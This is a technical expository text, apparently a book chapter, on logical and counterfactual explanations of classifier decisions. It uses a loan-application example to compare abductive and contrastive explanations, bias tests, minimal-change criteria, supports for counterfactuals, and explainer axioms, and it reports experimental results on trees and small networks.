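The logic's main operator is [X]φ, where X is a set of features. It means that φ is true at every input that agrees with the actual one on X, whatever the values of the other features. The weaker ⟨X⟩φ means that φ is true at at least one of those inputs.

Suppose we hold fixed Alice's gender and the fact that she rents. Her employment and address can then vary, which gives four inputs, and the classifier refuses all four. So [male, owner]refuse is true of Alice. (The brackets list the features held fixed, whatever their values, so "male" here means that her gender stays as it is.) Liu and Lorini call this reading, in which only chosen features are held fixed, *selectis paribus*, "selected things being equal".

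The ceteris paribus reading does the opposite, releasing the feature we are asking about and holding all the others fixed. If we fix Alice's employment, address and renting, only two inputs remain: her own and that of a man who is otherwise like her. The classifier accepts the man, so ⟨employed, center, owner⟩accept is true. But [employed, center, owner]accept is false, because the two inputs include Alice's own, which the classifier rejects. To say that a change of gender would change the decision, we have to mention the change inside the brackets' scope: at every input that agrees with Alice's on the other three features, if the applicant is male, the classifier accepts.

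[X]φ covers all the inputs that agree on X, without ranking them by similarity, whereas Girard and Triplett's strict evaluation considers only the closest of the worlds that agree on Γ. When X is empty, [∅]φ means that φ is true at every input. Liu and Lorini show that [∅] is enough to define all the other operators, though the definitions need a separate clause for each combination of values that the features in X can take. With no limit on the number of features, deciding whether a formula is true of some classifier is NP-complete if [∅] is the only operator. Allowing [X] for any X as shorthand makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder. With a fixed, finite list of features, both problems take only polynomial time.

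### Why the classifier refuses Alice

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) sort the logical work on explaining single decisions by the question it answers. An answer to "Why?" gives the minimal aspects of an input that guarantee the actual decision, while an answer to "Why not?" gives the minimal changes to the input that lead to a different one.

An abductive explanation answers the first question. It is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, and removing any feature from the set loses that guarantee. For Alice, the set is being a woman and renting, since, as we saw, the classifier refuses every woman who rents. If we release her gender, the guarantee fails, because the classifier accepts an employed man who rents. If we release whether she rents, it fails again, because the classifier accepts an employed woman who owns. Although nobody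 gets a loan without a job, Alice's employment is not part of the explanation, because having a job did not contribute to her refusal.

A contrastive explanation answers the second question. It is a set of features that can alter the decision if they change while all the others stay fixed. Again, no smaller part of the set is enough. Alice has two contrastive explanations, each with a single feature. One is that she is a woman, and the other is that she rents.

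An applicant can also have several abductive explanations. Take Carl, an employed man who owns his flat, whom the same classifier accepts. His job and gender together guarantee the acceptance, and so do his job and ownership. His contrastive explanations are his job alone, and his gender together with his ownership, because with his job unchanged he would be rejected only if he were a woman who rents. The two kinds of explanation determine each other, because every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation and contains only the features it needs to do so. If it shared none with a particular contrastive explanation, all the features in that contrastive explanation could change, and so could the decision. The same holds with the two kinds swapped.

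With infinitely many features, an abductive explanation may not exist. Liu and Lorini imagine a classifier that gives one output when all of infinitely many features are true and a different one when exactly one is false, so no finite set of features guarantees the first output. No real classifier has this problem, but an observer may not know which rule a real classifier uses. *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) represents a black box as a set of decision functions compatible with what an observer knows. Suppose an auditor knows that the bank uses either Alice's classifier or a stricter one, which accepts only employed owners. Both refuse Alice. Under the first rule, her abductive explanation is that she is a woman and rents. Under the second, it is only that she rents. The auditor knows that the refusal has an explanation, but not which one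 it is or whether it includes her gender.

Yes-or-no features also obscure a difference between abductive and contrastive explanations. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) say that an abductive explanation concerns all the inputs that agree with the actual one on certain features, while a contrastive explanation requires only one input with a different decision. A yes-or-no feature can be changed in only one way, so "can alter the decision" and "would alter the decision" are equivalent.

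When a feature has three possible values, supposing that it had a particular other value is different from supposing only that it lacked its actual one. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would pick the mountains if she liked skiing, but still the cinema if she liked climbing. So "if she had liked skiing, the decision would have been different" is true, but "if she had not liked reading, the decision would have been different" is not, because skiing and climbing are equally small changes and lead to different decisions. The same holds under Lewis's treatment of ties.

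Amgoud and Cooper base their classification on this contrast between "if it were the case that E" and "if it were not the case that E". They think people would generally prefer the second form, since it covers every alternative value in one short sentence. But it is not always available. On the freezing day, whether the temperature, the activity or both change, some new values could leave the decision the same. Nearly all existing explainers produce the weakest version of the first form, which guarantees a different decision only if the rest of the input stays the same.

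### The closest input by Hamming distance

Liu and Lorini define counterfactual conditionals using the Hamming distance between inputs, which is the number of features on which they differ. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true at an input if B holds at all the nearest inputs where A holds. When the distance counts every feature, this definition satisfies the conditions of Lewis's logic VC.

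"If Alice had been male or an owner, the classifier would have accepted her" is true because the classifier accepts both of the closest inputs where she is one or the other, each a single change away. "If Alice had been male or unemployed, the classifier would have accepted her" is false because the closest inputs include an unemployed woman, whom the classifier refuses. Adding a condition to the "if" part can also make a true counterfactual false, as it should. The classifier would have accepted Alice if she had been male, but not if she had been male and unemployed.

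Liu and Lorini also allow the count to cover only some of the features, but this can violate centering. If we count only employment, every employed applicant is at distance zero from Alice, including the men and the owners. "If Alice were employed, the classifier would refuse her" is then false, even though Alice is employed and the classifier does refuse her. Centering fails here because the count ignores differences in the other features, and those differences decide the outcome.

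How do these counterfactuals relate to contrastive explanations? One result, Proposition 7 in Liu and Lorini's paper, has two parts:

- If a set of features is a contrastive explanation of a decision, then the decision would have been different if all those features had been different.
- If the set contains a single feature, the converse also holds.

The first part is easy to check. Flipping exactly the features in the explanation gives the closest input where all of them are different, and by definition the decision changes there.

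The converse can fail for sets of two or more features. Suppose a classifier refuses applicants only if they have both missed a payment and exceeded their overdraft, and it refuses an applicant who has done both. The classifier would have accepted her if she had done neither, so the counterfactual is true. But the two facts together are not a contrastive explanation, because changing either of them would have been enough. An applicant given only the counterfactual may reasonably but wrongly conclude that she needs both changes. A contrastive explanation rules this out because every feature in it has to change.

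The equivalence in the second part of the proposition is guaranteed only if the input with that one feature flipped is possible, and Liu and Lorini's models do not always include that input. Suppose a classifier's only features are gender and pregnancy, and the modeller has excluded pregnant men. The classifier refuses a pregnant woman and accepts a man who is not pregnant. His input is the closest possible one to hers in which the gender is male, so "if she had been male, the classifier would have accepted her" is true. Yet her gender is not a contrastive explanation, because no possible input differs from hers in gender alone.

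### A test for bias

Alice may want to know whether the refusal was biased. Liu and Lorini divide the features into protected ones, such as gender, and unprotected ones. A decision is biased if an input that differs from the actual one only in protected features gets a different decision. In the notation above, this means ⟨the unprotected features⟩(a different decision) is true.

In the example, gender and address are protected, and employment and ownership are not. With Alice's employment and renting held fixed, the classifier would accept her if she were a man, so the refusal is biased. Liu and Lorini prove that a decision is biased in this sense exactly when it has a contrastive explanation containing only protected features. Alice's being a woman is such an explanation.

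The test applies to individual decisions rather than to the classifier as a whole. Carl's acceptance passes because an employed owner gets the loan whatever their gender and address. The refusal of an unemployed woman who rents also passes, because an unemployed man in her position would be refused too. The rule that hurt Alice applies to both of them, yet an auditor who happened to draw only such cases would find no failures.

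The test also misses a different kind of case. Chang's lending system had two separate grounds for refusing Robert, his age and his low income. If age is protected and income is not, the test holds his income fixed and finds no bias. His only contrastive explanation contains both features. But his age alone is an abductive explanation, because the system refuses every old applicant regardless of their other features. An auditor could therefore also look for abductive explanations that contain only protected features. This check would detect the bias in Robert's refusal but not in Alice's, because being a woman guarantees refusal only if she also rents. The two checks find different cases, so it makes sense to run both.

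### Starting from the features or from the decision

So far the "if" part has been about features and the "then" part about the decision, as in "If these features had been different, would the decision have been different?" We can also reverse them and ask, "If the decision had been different, which features would have been different?"

The answers can differ even when the worlds and their distances are the same. If Alice had been male, the classifier would have accepted her, and the same is true if she had been an owner. The closest inputs that the classifier accepts are an employed man who rents and an employed woman who owns, and they are equally close to Alice's. So if the classifier had accepted her, she would have been male or an owner but not both, and she would still have had her job. Because either change would have been enough, it is not true that she would have been male if the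 classifier had accepted her, or that she would have been an owner.

Search methods like that of Wachter and colleagues answer the second question but present the result as an answer to the first. They start from the decision, but the explanation they give starts from the features. That explanation is true but can mislead, because someone who hears "if you had owned a property, you would have got the loan" may take it as an account of what kept her from getting the loan. In Alice's case, that account would leave out her gender.

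The second question is odd by Lewis's own standards. Under his 1979 priorities, the nearest world in which the bank's computer accepts Alice would be one where she submits exactly the same application and a small miracle in the machine changes the output. Her features would therefore have been the same even if the decision had been different. The question gets a more useful answer in Liu and Lorini's logic only because f determines the decision for every input there, so a different decision requires a different input.

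Philosophers call this backtracking. We keep the laws fixed and trace the difference back to earlier conditions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) argues that this suits diagnosis, where we want to know how a different outcome would most likely have come about. It proposes explaining a decision by the alternative input that is the most probable source of a different decision. The probability can reflect both how close an input is and how common it is, so this method could break Alice's tie, which counting features cannot do. The paper also cites experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual state, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. So the wording of an explanation may influence which of the two questions people think it answers.

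Liu and Lorini use the second direction for a classifier that can abstain. To find its approximate decision on an input, they ask what it would have decided if it had made a definite decision. They look at the closest inputs with definite outputs, and if those outputs disagree, there is no approximate decision.

### Which changes count as smallest

The rules for keeping conditions fixed give different answers to the second question, and these answers correspond to two kinds of smallest change that computer scientists already distinguish. Suppose that Γ contains all the features, that the "if" part is "the decision is different", and that all inputs except the actual one start out equally close.

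Strict evaluation makes every conclusion vacuously true here, because the only input that agrees with the actual input on every feature is the actual input itself, and its decision is not different. We therefore need one of the relaxed rules.

An input's agreement set is now the set of features it leaves unchanged. Under naive counting, with no prior ranking to break ties, the closest inputs are therefore all those that alter the decision by changing the fewest features, so closeness is again measured by Hamming distance. Ignatiev and colleagues describe the result as the contrastive explanations with the fewest features, together with every input that alters the decision by changing only the features in one of them.

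Under maximal supersets, one input is closer than another if it changes only some of the features that the other changes. An input with a different decision is therefore among the closest if no other input with a different decision changes only some of the same features. The definition of a contrastive explanation has the same minimality requirement, so maximal supersets picks every contrastive explanation, not only the shortest ones.

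Carl's case shows the difference. The classifier stops accepting him if he loses his job, or if his gender and his ownership both change. Leaving his address alone, there are five ways to alter the decision:

| Features changed | Features kept | Closest under naive counting | Closest under maximal supersets |
|---|---|---|---|
| job | gender, ownership | yes | yes |
| gender, ownership | job | no | yes |
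| job, gender | ownership | no | no |
| job, ownership | gender | no | no |
| job, gender, ownership | none | no | no |

The last three rows are ruled out under maximal supersets because the first row, which changes only the job, keeps everything they keep and more. The second row remains because it keeps the job, which the first row changes.

According to naive counting, if the classifier had refused Carl, he would have been unemployed and still a man. According to maximal supersets, he might instead have been an employed woman who rents, like Alice. The first answer is shorter and a reasonable place to start when advising Carl on how to stay eligible. An auditor should want the second, because the first doesn't show that gender plays any part in the classifier's decisions.

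Researchers use both kinds of minimal change. Geibinger and colleagues note that contrastive explanations are usually minimal in the sense of maximal supersets, while their own method, which finds the smallest modification to an input, returns those with the fewest features. Amgoud and Cooper define an explainer of each kind and observe that the other explainer also returns everything the fewest-features explainer does, as in Carl's case. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) defines a minimal change relative to whatever order the user supplies.

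If every combination of features is a possible input and there is no prior ranking, Delkos and Girlando's disagreement update gives the same result here as naive counting. Its weights come from counting worlds, and each new value holds at exactly half of all inputs, so every changed feature has the same weight and only the number of changes matters. The update is designed to treat some conditions as more important than others, but here it can do so only after somebody ranks the inputs.

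Counting also depends on how the bank keeps its records. Suppose it stores each applicant's title, Mr or Ms, as well as their gender, and requires the two to match. Turning Alice into a man now takes two changes, while making her an owner still takes one. Under naive counting, there is no longer a tie, and if the classifier had accepted her, she would have been a woman who owned a property. The explanation that mentions her gender is excluded because the bank recorded her gender twice. Maximal supersets still returns both explanations, since neither set of changes contains the other.

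## Finding the features that must stay fixed

The classifier that rejected Alice's loan application would have accepted it if she had owned a property and all her other features had stayed the same. But by the time she has bought a property, she may also have moved out of the city centre or lost her job. Moving would make no difference, but losing her job would lead to another rejection. She cannot learn this from a contrastive explanation, which holds all other features fixed without identifying which ones must stay fixed for her to get the loan.

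### What a single altered input leaves out

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue more broadly, in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, that one altered input can't show how much each feature matters, how the score varies with a feature, or how the features interact. In their example, Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, would have got his loan if he had earned $35,000. Very different lending rules could produce that result. His salary may have no effect until it reaches $35,000, or the system may also accept him at $34,000 if he enrols on an MBA. They compare such explanations to physicists offering a few what-ifs instead of looking for the governing equation.

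They take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, we explain an outcome by giving the actual values of its causes and a generalisation that relates changes in those causes to changes in the outcome. For a classifier, the generalisation can be an equation that approximates its behaviour near the given input.

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) had already introduced CLEAR, a method for finding such equations. CLEAR first changes one feature at a time until the decision flips, and records the size of the change. Next it generates 50,000 random inputs and picks about 200 that lie between the actual input and the nearest points just past the decision boundary. It fits a regression equation to the model's outputs on these inputs, adding terms for interactions between features where they help. Finally, it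 solves the equation for the change that should flip the decision and compares the answer with the change recorded in the first step. By this measure, CLEAR's equations were on average over 40% more faithful than those of LIME, a popular method that fits simpler equations and does not check them in this way.

Even so, the equation only approximates how the network combines features. In one example, a network gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the network's output to 57%, while CLEAR's equation predicted 61%. Close to the decision boundary, an error of four percentage points could make the equation predict the wrong decision.

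Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, are more worried about what a true counterfactual can conceal. They describe three ways in which it is incomplete:

- It does not state its ceteris paribus conditions, so the new decision does not follow logically from the change it mentions.
- It does not cover all the conditions that lead to that decision for other people.
- It may mention only one of several changes that would have altered the decision for this person.

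A bank can exploit the last of these gaps. Suppose it refuses a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €100,000. This can be true even if the bank would have accepted a man on €50,000. The bank can then cite her income and leave out her sex. Asher and colleagues therefore require a fair explanation to reveal every prejudicial factor that affected the person. It should also correct any mistaken or incomplete belief that made the decision surprising to them.

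### The change, the witness and the support

Ignatiev and colleagues propose an explanation that is more informative than an altered input but does not require an equation. It has three parts:

- the changed features;
- a witness, which is an input that differs from the actual one only in those features and gets a different decision;
- the support, which consists of the unchanged features that must keep their actual values for the change to be guaranteed to work.

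All the other features can take any values, in any combination, without changing the new decision. Ignatiev and colleagues call this a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, because its "if" part joins conditions only with "and".

Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features, which outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. We can think of it as a bank that accepts anyone who has both a job (x₁) and a property (x₂), and also anyone who has a guarantor (x₃). The actual input is (1, 0, 0), an applicant with a job but no property and no guarantor, and the bank refuses her. She has two explanations:

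- Change x₂ to 1. The witness is (1, 1, 0) and the support is x₁. If she buys a property and keeps her job, the bank will accept her with or without a guarantor.
- Change x₃ to 1. The witness is (1, 0, 1) and the support is empty. If she finds a guarantor, the bank will accept her whatever happens to her job and whether or not she buys a property.

The closest inputs with a different decision are the same two witnesses, so on the closest-world account, the output would have been 1 if x₂ or x₃ had been 1. This is true, but it leaves out that the property helps only while she has a job. If she bought a property and then lost her job, she would be at (0, 1, 0), which the bank refuses.

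We can write both explanations in Liu and Lorini's notation, where the brackets list the features held fixed. The first becomes [x₁](if x₂, accept) and the second becomes [∅](if x₃, accept). Each covers every input that matches the actual one on the fixed features, regardless of how close that input is. This makes it a strict conditional, the kind Lewis rejected as an account of ordinary counterfactuals. Unlike in Lewis's account, antecedent strengthening is valid here, so we can add any condition about the free features to the "if" part of a true explanation without making it false.

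This would have helped the applicant whose bank requires either a guarantor or an income of at least 4.5 times the sum requested. The support for raising her income to £45,000 is the requested sum of £10,000. If she had known this, she would not have expected the bank to accept her when she asked for £15,000.

The support is still coarse, because it either fixes a feature at its exact value or lets it take any value. With an income of £45,000, she would also be accepted if she asked for £9,000, but a support can't express this. The support also depends on the witness. If the bank never lends more than £20,000, an income of £90,000 gets her a loan of any size the bank offers, so the support is empty. A larger change can therefore require fewer features to stay fixed, and the closest accepted input may be the one that requires the most.

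The support provides the ceteris paribus conditions that Asher and colleagues found missing. It also shows some of the interactions that White and d'Avila Garcez wanted to see, though not how much each feature matters. But it does not stop a bank from choosing a convenient explanation. If the explanation changes Alice's property ownership, the support is her job, and her gender can vary. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would get the loan if she owned a property and kept her job, whatever her gender. This makes the classifier sound fair. The bias appears only in her other explanation, so an auditor still needs the full list of possible changes.

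### How the algorithm works

To find these explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues use a solver, a program that either finds an input with specified properties or proves that none exists. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a contrastive explanation. At first, let every feature vary. Then take the features one at a time and ask the solver whether the decision can still change if this feature also keeps its actual value. If it can, fix the feature and record the input that the solver found as the new witness. If it cannot, let the feature go on varying. The features that can still vary at the end are the changed features.
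2. If desired, look for a better witness that changes the same features.
3. Find an abductive explanation of the witness's decision. At first, hold every feature at its value in the witness. Then take the unchanged features one at a time and ask whether the new decision is still guaranteed if this feature varies too. If it is, release the feature. The unchanged features that remain are the support.

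Suppose we run this on (1, 0, 0) and test the features in the order x₃, x₁, x₂. With x₃ fixed at 0, the input (1, 1, 0) still gets a different decision, so x₃ stays fixed. The same input shows that x₁ can stay fixed too. Fixing x₂ as well would leave only the actual input, so x₂ is the changed feature and (1, 1, 0) is the witness. In the third step, releasing x₁ would allow (0, 1, 0), which the classifier rejects, so x₁ belongs to the support. Releasing x₃ is safe because x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Testing the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ instead gives the other explanation, where x₃ changes and the support is empty.

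The third step doesn't test the changed features, because any set of features that guarantees the witness's decision must include all of them. If such a set left one out, we could start from the witness and return every feature outside the set to its actual value. The features in the set would keep their values, so the decision would still be the new one. But this input would differ from the actual input in only some of the changed features, so a smaller change would have been enough, which contradicts the first step. The other features in a set that guarantees the witness's decision are the support.

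Asher and colleagues had already shown how to turn a counterfactual into a minimal logical guarantee by using a solver to prune the altered input. The newer proof shows that this pruning never removes any part of a change that was already minimal.

The algorithm needs no measure of distance and does not have to find every closest input. The number of solver calls grows only linearly with the number of features, although a single call can take a long time.

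### Trees and small networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets, each a table with 7 to 60 features. For each dataset they used an ensemble of decision trees, which adds up the scores of many small trees, and a ReLU network. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

They first compared their method with a full enumeration of the closest worlds, meaning every input that gets a different decision with the fewest changed features. They could do this only for the trees. A tree compares each feature with a few thresholds, so all the values between two neighbouring thresholds can count as one value. A network can have infinitely many closest inputs.

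Even for the trees, the enumeration hit the five-minute time limit in 428 cases, about 11% of the total. In the others it found between 1 and 17,697 closest worlds, with a median of 19. The number can be this large because the Hamming distance ignores the size of a change, so all the values of a feature that would flip the decision are equally close. The new algorithm finished every case, with a median time of half a second. However, the enumeration solves a harder problem, since it returns all the closest worlds, while the algorithm returns one witness with its support.

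The supports were much larger for the networks than for the trees:

| | Trees | Networks | Networks, improved witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features, mean (median) | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Features in the support, mean (median) | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) | 19.3 (16) |
| Free features, mean | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Explanations with no free features | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The figure for the trees is partly an artefact, because some tree ensembles ignore most of their inputs. For one dataset with 58 features, the ensemble uses only one, so the other 57 are trivially free. If we count only the features each ensemble uses, 48.9% are free on average.

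For the networks, "other things being equal" often has to mean that almost every other feature stays fixed. On one dataset with 20 features, only 1.6% of features were free, and 71% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness itself. This is probably because a network usually gives some weight to every input. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of values of the free features, including combinations that no real person has.

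About 35% of the witnesses that the solver first found for the networks were also poorly chosen, because they lay almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a tiny change in another feature can reverse the decision. The optional second step moves the witness away from the boundary while changing the same features. This raised the share of free features to 22.2%, but most features still had to stay fixed.

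Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with three explainers that return a single altered input. The first, DiCE, was designed to find several different counterfactuals for an input, but here they used it to find only one. The second, Growing Spheres, samples inputs at increasing distances from the actual one until the decision changes. The third was a software library's implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method.

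| Explainer | Features changed, trees (mean) | New method changed no more, trees | Features changed, networks (mean) | New method changed no more, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.3 | 87.2% | 2.1 | 79.9% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 95.3% | 9.8 | 97.2% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 100% | 20.1 | 99.7% |

The guarantee therefore did not usually require extra changes. But these results do not rank the methods fairly, as Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises a weighted sum of changes, not the number of features changed, and the library's version starts its search from a random example that already has the desired decision. DiCE was also faster on the trees.

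On some datasets, DiCE also changed fewer features. For the networks trained on the dataset with 58 features, it changed 4.2 on average, compared with 6.1 for the new method. This can happen because the new method's first step finds a contrastive explanation, which may not be the one with the fewest features.

The researchers then computed abductive explanations for the altered inputs that the other explainers had found. If such an explanation leaves out a changed feature, the new decision stays the same whatever value that feature takes, including its original one, so the change was unnecessary. For the trees, this happened with 22.6% of DiCE's inputs and 99.2% of those from Wachter and colleagues' method. In the latter group, half the changed features were unnecessary on average.

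### Larger networks

The networks in these experiments were tiny. Each had 7 to 60 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and at most 1,121 parameters, while a large language model has billions. The algorithm's success on them is weak evidence that it would finish on a large network, because each question to the solver gets harder as the network grows. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that such questions about neural networks are NP-complete, which means no known method answers all of them quickly.

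That paper's remedy is to start with a simplified version of the network, built so that any set of features that guarantees the simplified network's decision also guarantees the original's. This set may be larger than necessary, so the method adds detail to the simplified network step by step, shrinking the set until it is minimal for the original network.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and computes abductive explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Exact methods are not feasible at that size. Testing features one at a time is slow, but letting several vary at once is unsafe if we have tested them only separately. For example, the classifier that refuses only applicants who have both missed a payment and exceeded their overdraft will accept an applicant who has done neither. It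 will still accept her if either fact alone varies, but it may refuse her if both vary.

FAME avoids this by adding up worst cases. For each rival class i, it computes a bound bᵢ on how far that class's score could exceed the score of the predicted class while every pixel keeps its value. It also computes cᵢⱼ, the most that releasing pixel j could add to this bound. It is safe to release a whole set of pixels A if, for every rival class i,

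bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the pixels j in A. Even if every released pixel did its worst at the same time, no rival class could then overtake the predicted one. FAME looks for the largest set that passes this test, then tightens the bounds and repeats the process.

This speed has two drawbacks. The bounds are conservative, so the method may hold pixels fixed that could safely vary. The guarantee also covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so a "free" pixel may be free to change only slightly.

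Neither paper computes supports for counterfactual changes, but finding an abductive explanation is the third step of Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm. In principle, someone could apply FAME to a witness and obtain a support. That support would be weaker than the ones above, because an applicant's free features could change only slightly, not arbitrarily. The proof about the changed features might also no longer apply, because it relies on an input where some of them have returned to their actual values, and that input may lie outside the region the guarantee covers. The algorithm would have to keep the changed features fixed without that justification.

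### Why some changes need a support

It would be simpler to give people only changes that work whatever else happens, like finding a guarantor. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can always do this. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and an input and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a list of feature values. They then consider nine axioms that an explainer might satisfy:

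| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that the input has |
| Coreness | An explanation lists only values shared by every input with this decision |
| Sceptical Validity | If exactly the listed values change, in any way, the decision changes |
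| Novelty | An explanation lists only values that the input lacks |
| Strong Validity | Every input with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting the listed values into the actual input changes the decision |

Seven combinations of these axioms are impossible, and one of them is Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. The "exclusive or" function shows why. It has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the input is (0, 0), so the output is 0. Novelty leaves only three possible explanations:

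- "x₁ = 1" violates Strong Validity, because (1, 1) has that value and its output is also 0.
- "x₂ = 1" fails for the same reason.
- "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" describes only (1, 1), whose output is 0.

So no explanation satisfies both Novelty and Strong Validity, and Success fails. Changing x₁ alters the output only if x₂ stays at 0. That condition is a support, and Novelty excludes it because 0 is the actual value of x₂.

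Equivalence, Novelty and Non-Triviality also cannot all hold together, which rules out explanations that apply to a whole class. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both get output 0, so Equivalence requires them to have the same explanations. Under Novelty, those explanations can't use a value from either input, but together the inputs contain every possible value of each feature. Only the empty explanation remains, and Non-Triviality forbids it.

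Different choices of axioms lead to five types of explanation. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with the classifier that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on any hot day. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. In all other cases it chooses the cinema. For a friend who likes reading, on a freezing day, the five types give these results:

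| Type | Defining axioms | Does every input have one? | Examples for the freezing day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | no | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | no | none |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | yes | hot; freezing and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | no | hot; mild and climbing |
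| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | yes | hot; skiing |

"Skiing" is only a credulous reason because it depends on the temperature. If she had liked skiing but the day had been mild, the classifier would still have chosen the cinema. Adding "freezing" makes it a global sufficient reason, but the reason then includes a value that the input already has.

In this scheme, a sceptical sufficient reason is a change that needs no support, while a credulous one may need every other feature to stay fixed. The changes and their support together form a global sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore keep Success and Strong Validity and give up Novelty, but they list the old values separately from the new ones so that the applicant can still see what she has to change.

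Amgoud and Cooper also prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible explanations, places every change that works above everything else, and returns the top of the ranking. Any such explainer therefore behaves as if it had an order of closeness like Lewis's. The ranking is otherwise unrestricted and can differ from input to input, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one measure of distance over another.

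The types also differ in how hard they are to check. Suppose the features are all yes-or-no and the classifier is a known logical formula. To check a credulous reason, we put the new values into the actual input and run the classifier once. To check a sceptical or global sufficient reason, we have to rule out exceptions among all inputs with the listed values. Amgoud and Cooper show that this is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true whatever the truth values of its parts. Checking that a change is the smallest, whether by number of features or by distance, is also co-NP-complete, because we have to rule out every smaller change that might work.

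Finding a sceptical sufficient reason is easy for yes-or-no features. We flip every feature and run the classifier once. If the decision changes, the full list of flipped values is a sceptical sufficient reason. If it does not, no such reason exists, because the flipped input contains every new value and would be an exception to any shorter list. With "exclusive or", for example, flipping (0, 0) gives (1, 1), and the output is still 0. But even when this method succeeds, an applicant learns only that she would have got the loan if every feature had been different. Shortening the list requires checking that each shorter version still has no exceptions, which is the co-NP-complete problem again.

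## When features depend on one another

Lewis's 1973 book discusses the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." In a passage that Girard and Triplett quote, Lewis says there is no world where kangaroos have no tails and everything else is as it actually is. The more we try to keep the same, the stranger the remaining differences become. If the kangaroos' tracks in the sand stay the same, something quite different must produce them. If their genes stay the same, then either genes control growth differently or something unlike anything in our world removes the tails.

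A loan applicant's features depend on one another. People who earn more usually save more, and an applicant's years of work can't exceed their age. An explanation that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed may therefore describe an applicant who is unlikely or impossible.

Girard and Triplett require Γ to be independent of the "if" part. This has to mean more than logical independence, since it is logically possible for a tailless kangaroo to leave the usual tracks. The laws of nature must not connect Γ to the "if" part either. Those laws connect both tracks and genes to having a tail, so neither belongs in Γ.

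This condition specifies what to stop holding fixed, but not how it then changes. It also treats causes and effects alike. A kangaroo's genes are a cause of its tail, while its tracks are partly an effect of it. Someone asking what would happen to a kangaroo that lost its tail in an accident will want to hold its genes fixed and let its tracks change.

Under strict evaluation, an impossible combination makes a conditional and its opposite both true, which is a useful warning. There is no such warning with a neural network, because it computes an output for any list of numbers, even one describing a ten-year-old with forty years of work experience. Among the inputs that the network can process, any value of one feature can go with any value of another. The independence condition therefore always holds for those inputs, even though the features depend on one another in the population that the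 applicants come from.

### Three answers for one applicant

Suppose that an applicant earns £50,000 and has £20,000 in savings. In thousands of pounds, her savings obey the law

savings = 0.3 × salary + 5

The 5 is a background term for everything else that affects her savings, such as a gift or a low rent. The bank accepts anyone for whom salary + 2 × savings is at least 106. She scores 50 + 40 = 90, 16 too few. What would have had to be different for the bank to accept her?

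| Policy | Smallest change | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze her savings | salary up by 16 | 66 | 20 |
| Let her savings follow her salary | salary up by 10 | 60 | 23 |
| Keep the law and vary the background | background term up by 8 | 50 | 28 |

All three rows give a score of exactly 106. The first two show how much more she would have had to earn. For the third, we start from the decision and look for the smallest difference in background that would have led to acceptance.

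Freezing her savings gives an input-level explanation, the kind that Wachter and colleagues defined. It is true of the bank's rule, which accepts a salary of £66,000 with savings of £20,000. As advice, it overstates the salary she needs, because her savings would rise with her salary. If she earned £66,000 and saved as usual, she would have £24,800 in savings and a score of 115.6. She would have to get rid of £4,800 to match the explanation.

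Input-level explanations can also understate the change needed. The bank that requires an income of 4.5 times the loan would accept the earlier applicant at £45,000 if she still asked for £10,000. But if she always asks for a third of her income, her income will always be three times the loan, and no pay rise will get her accepted.

### Letting the effects follow

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people learn from a counterfactual explanation where they need to get to, but not how to get there. "Recourse" means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. In one example, a team wants to increase the yield of its rice paddy by moving it. A model that holds temperature fixed may recommend a higher site, but if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move may not improve the predicted yield.

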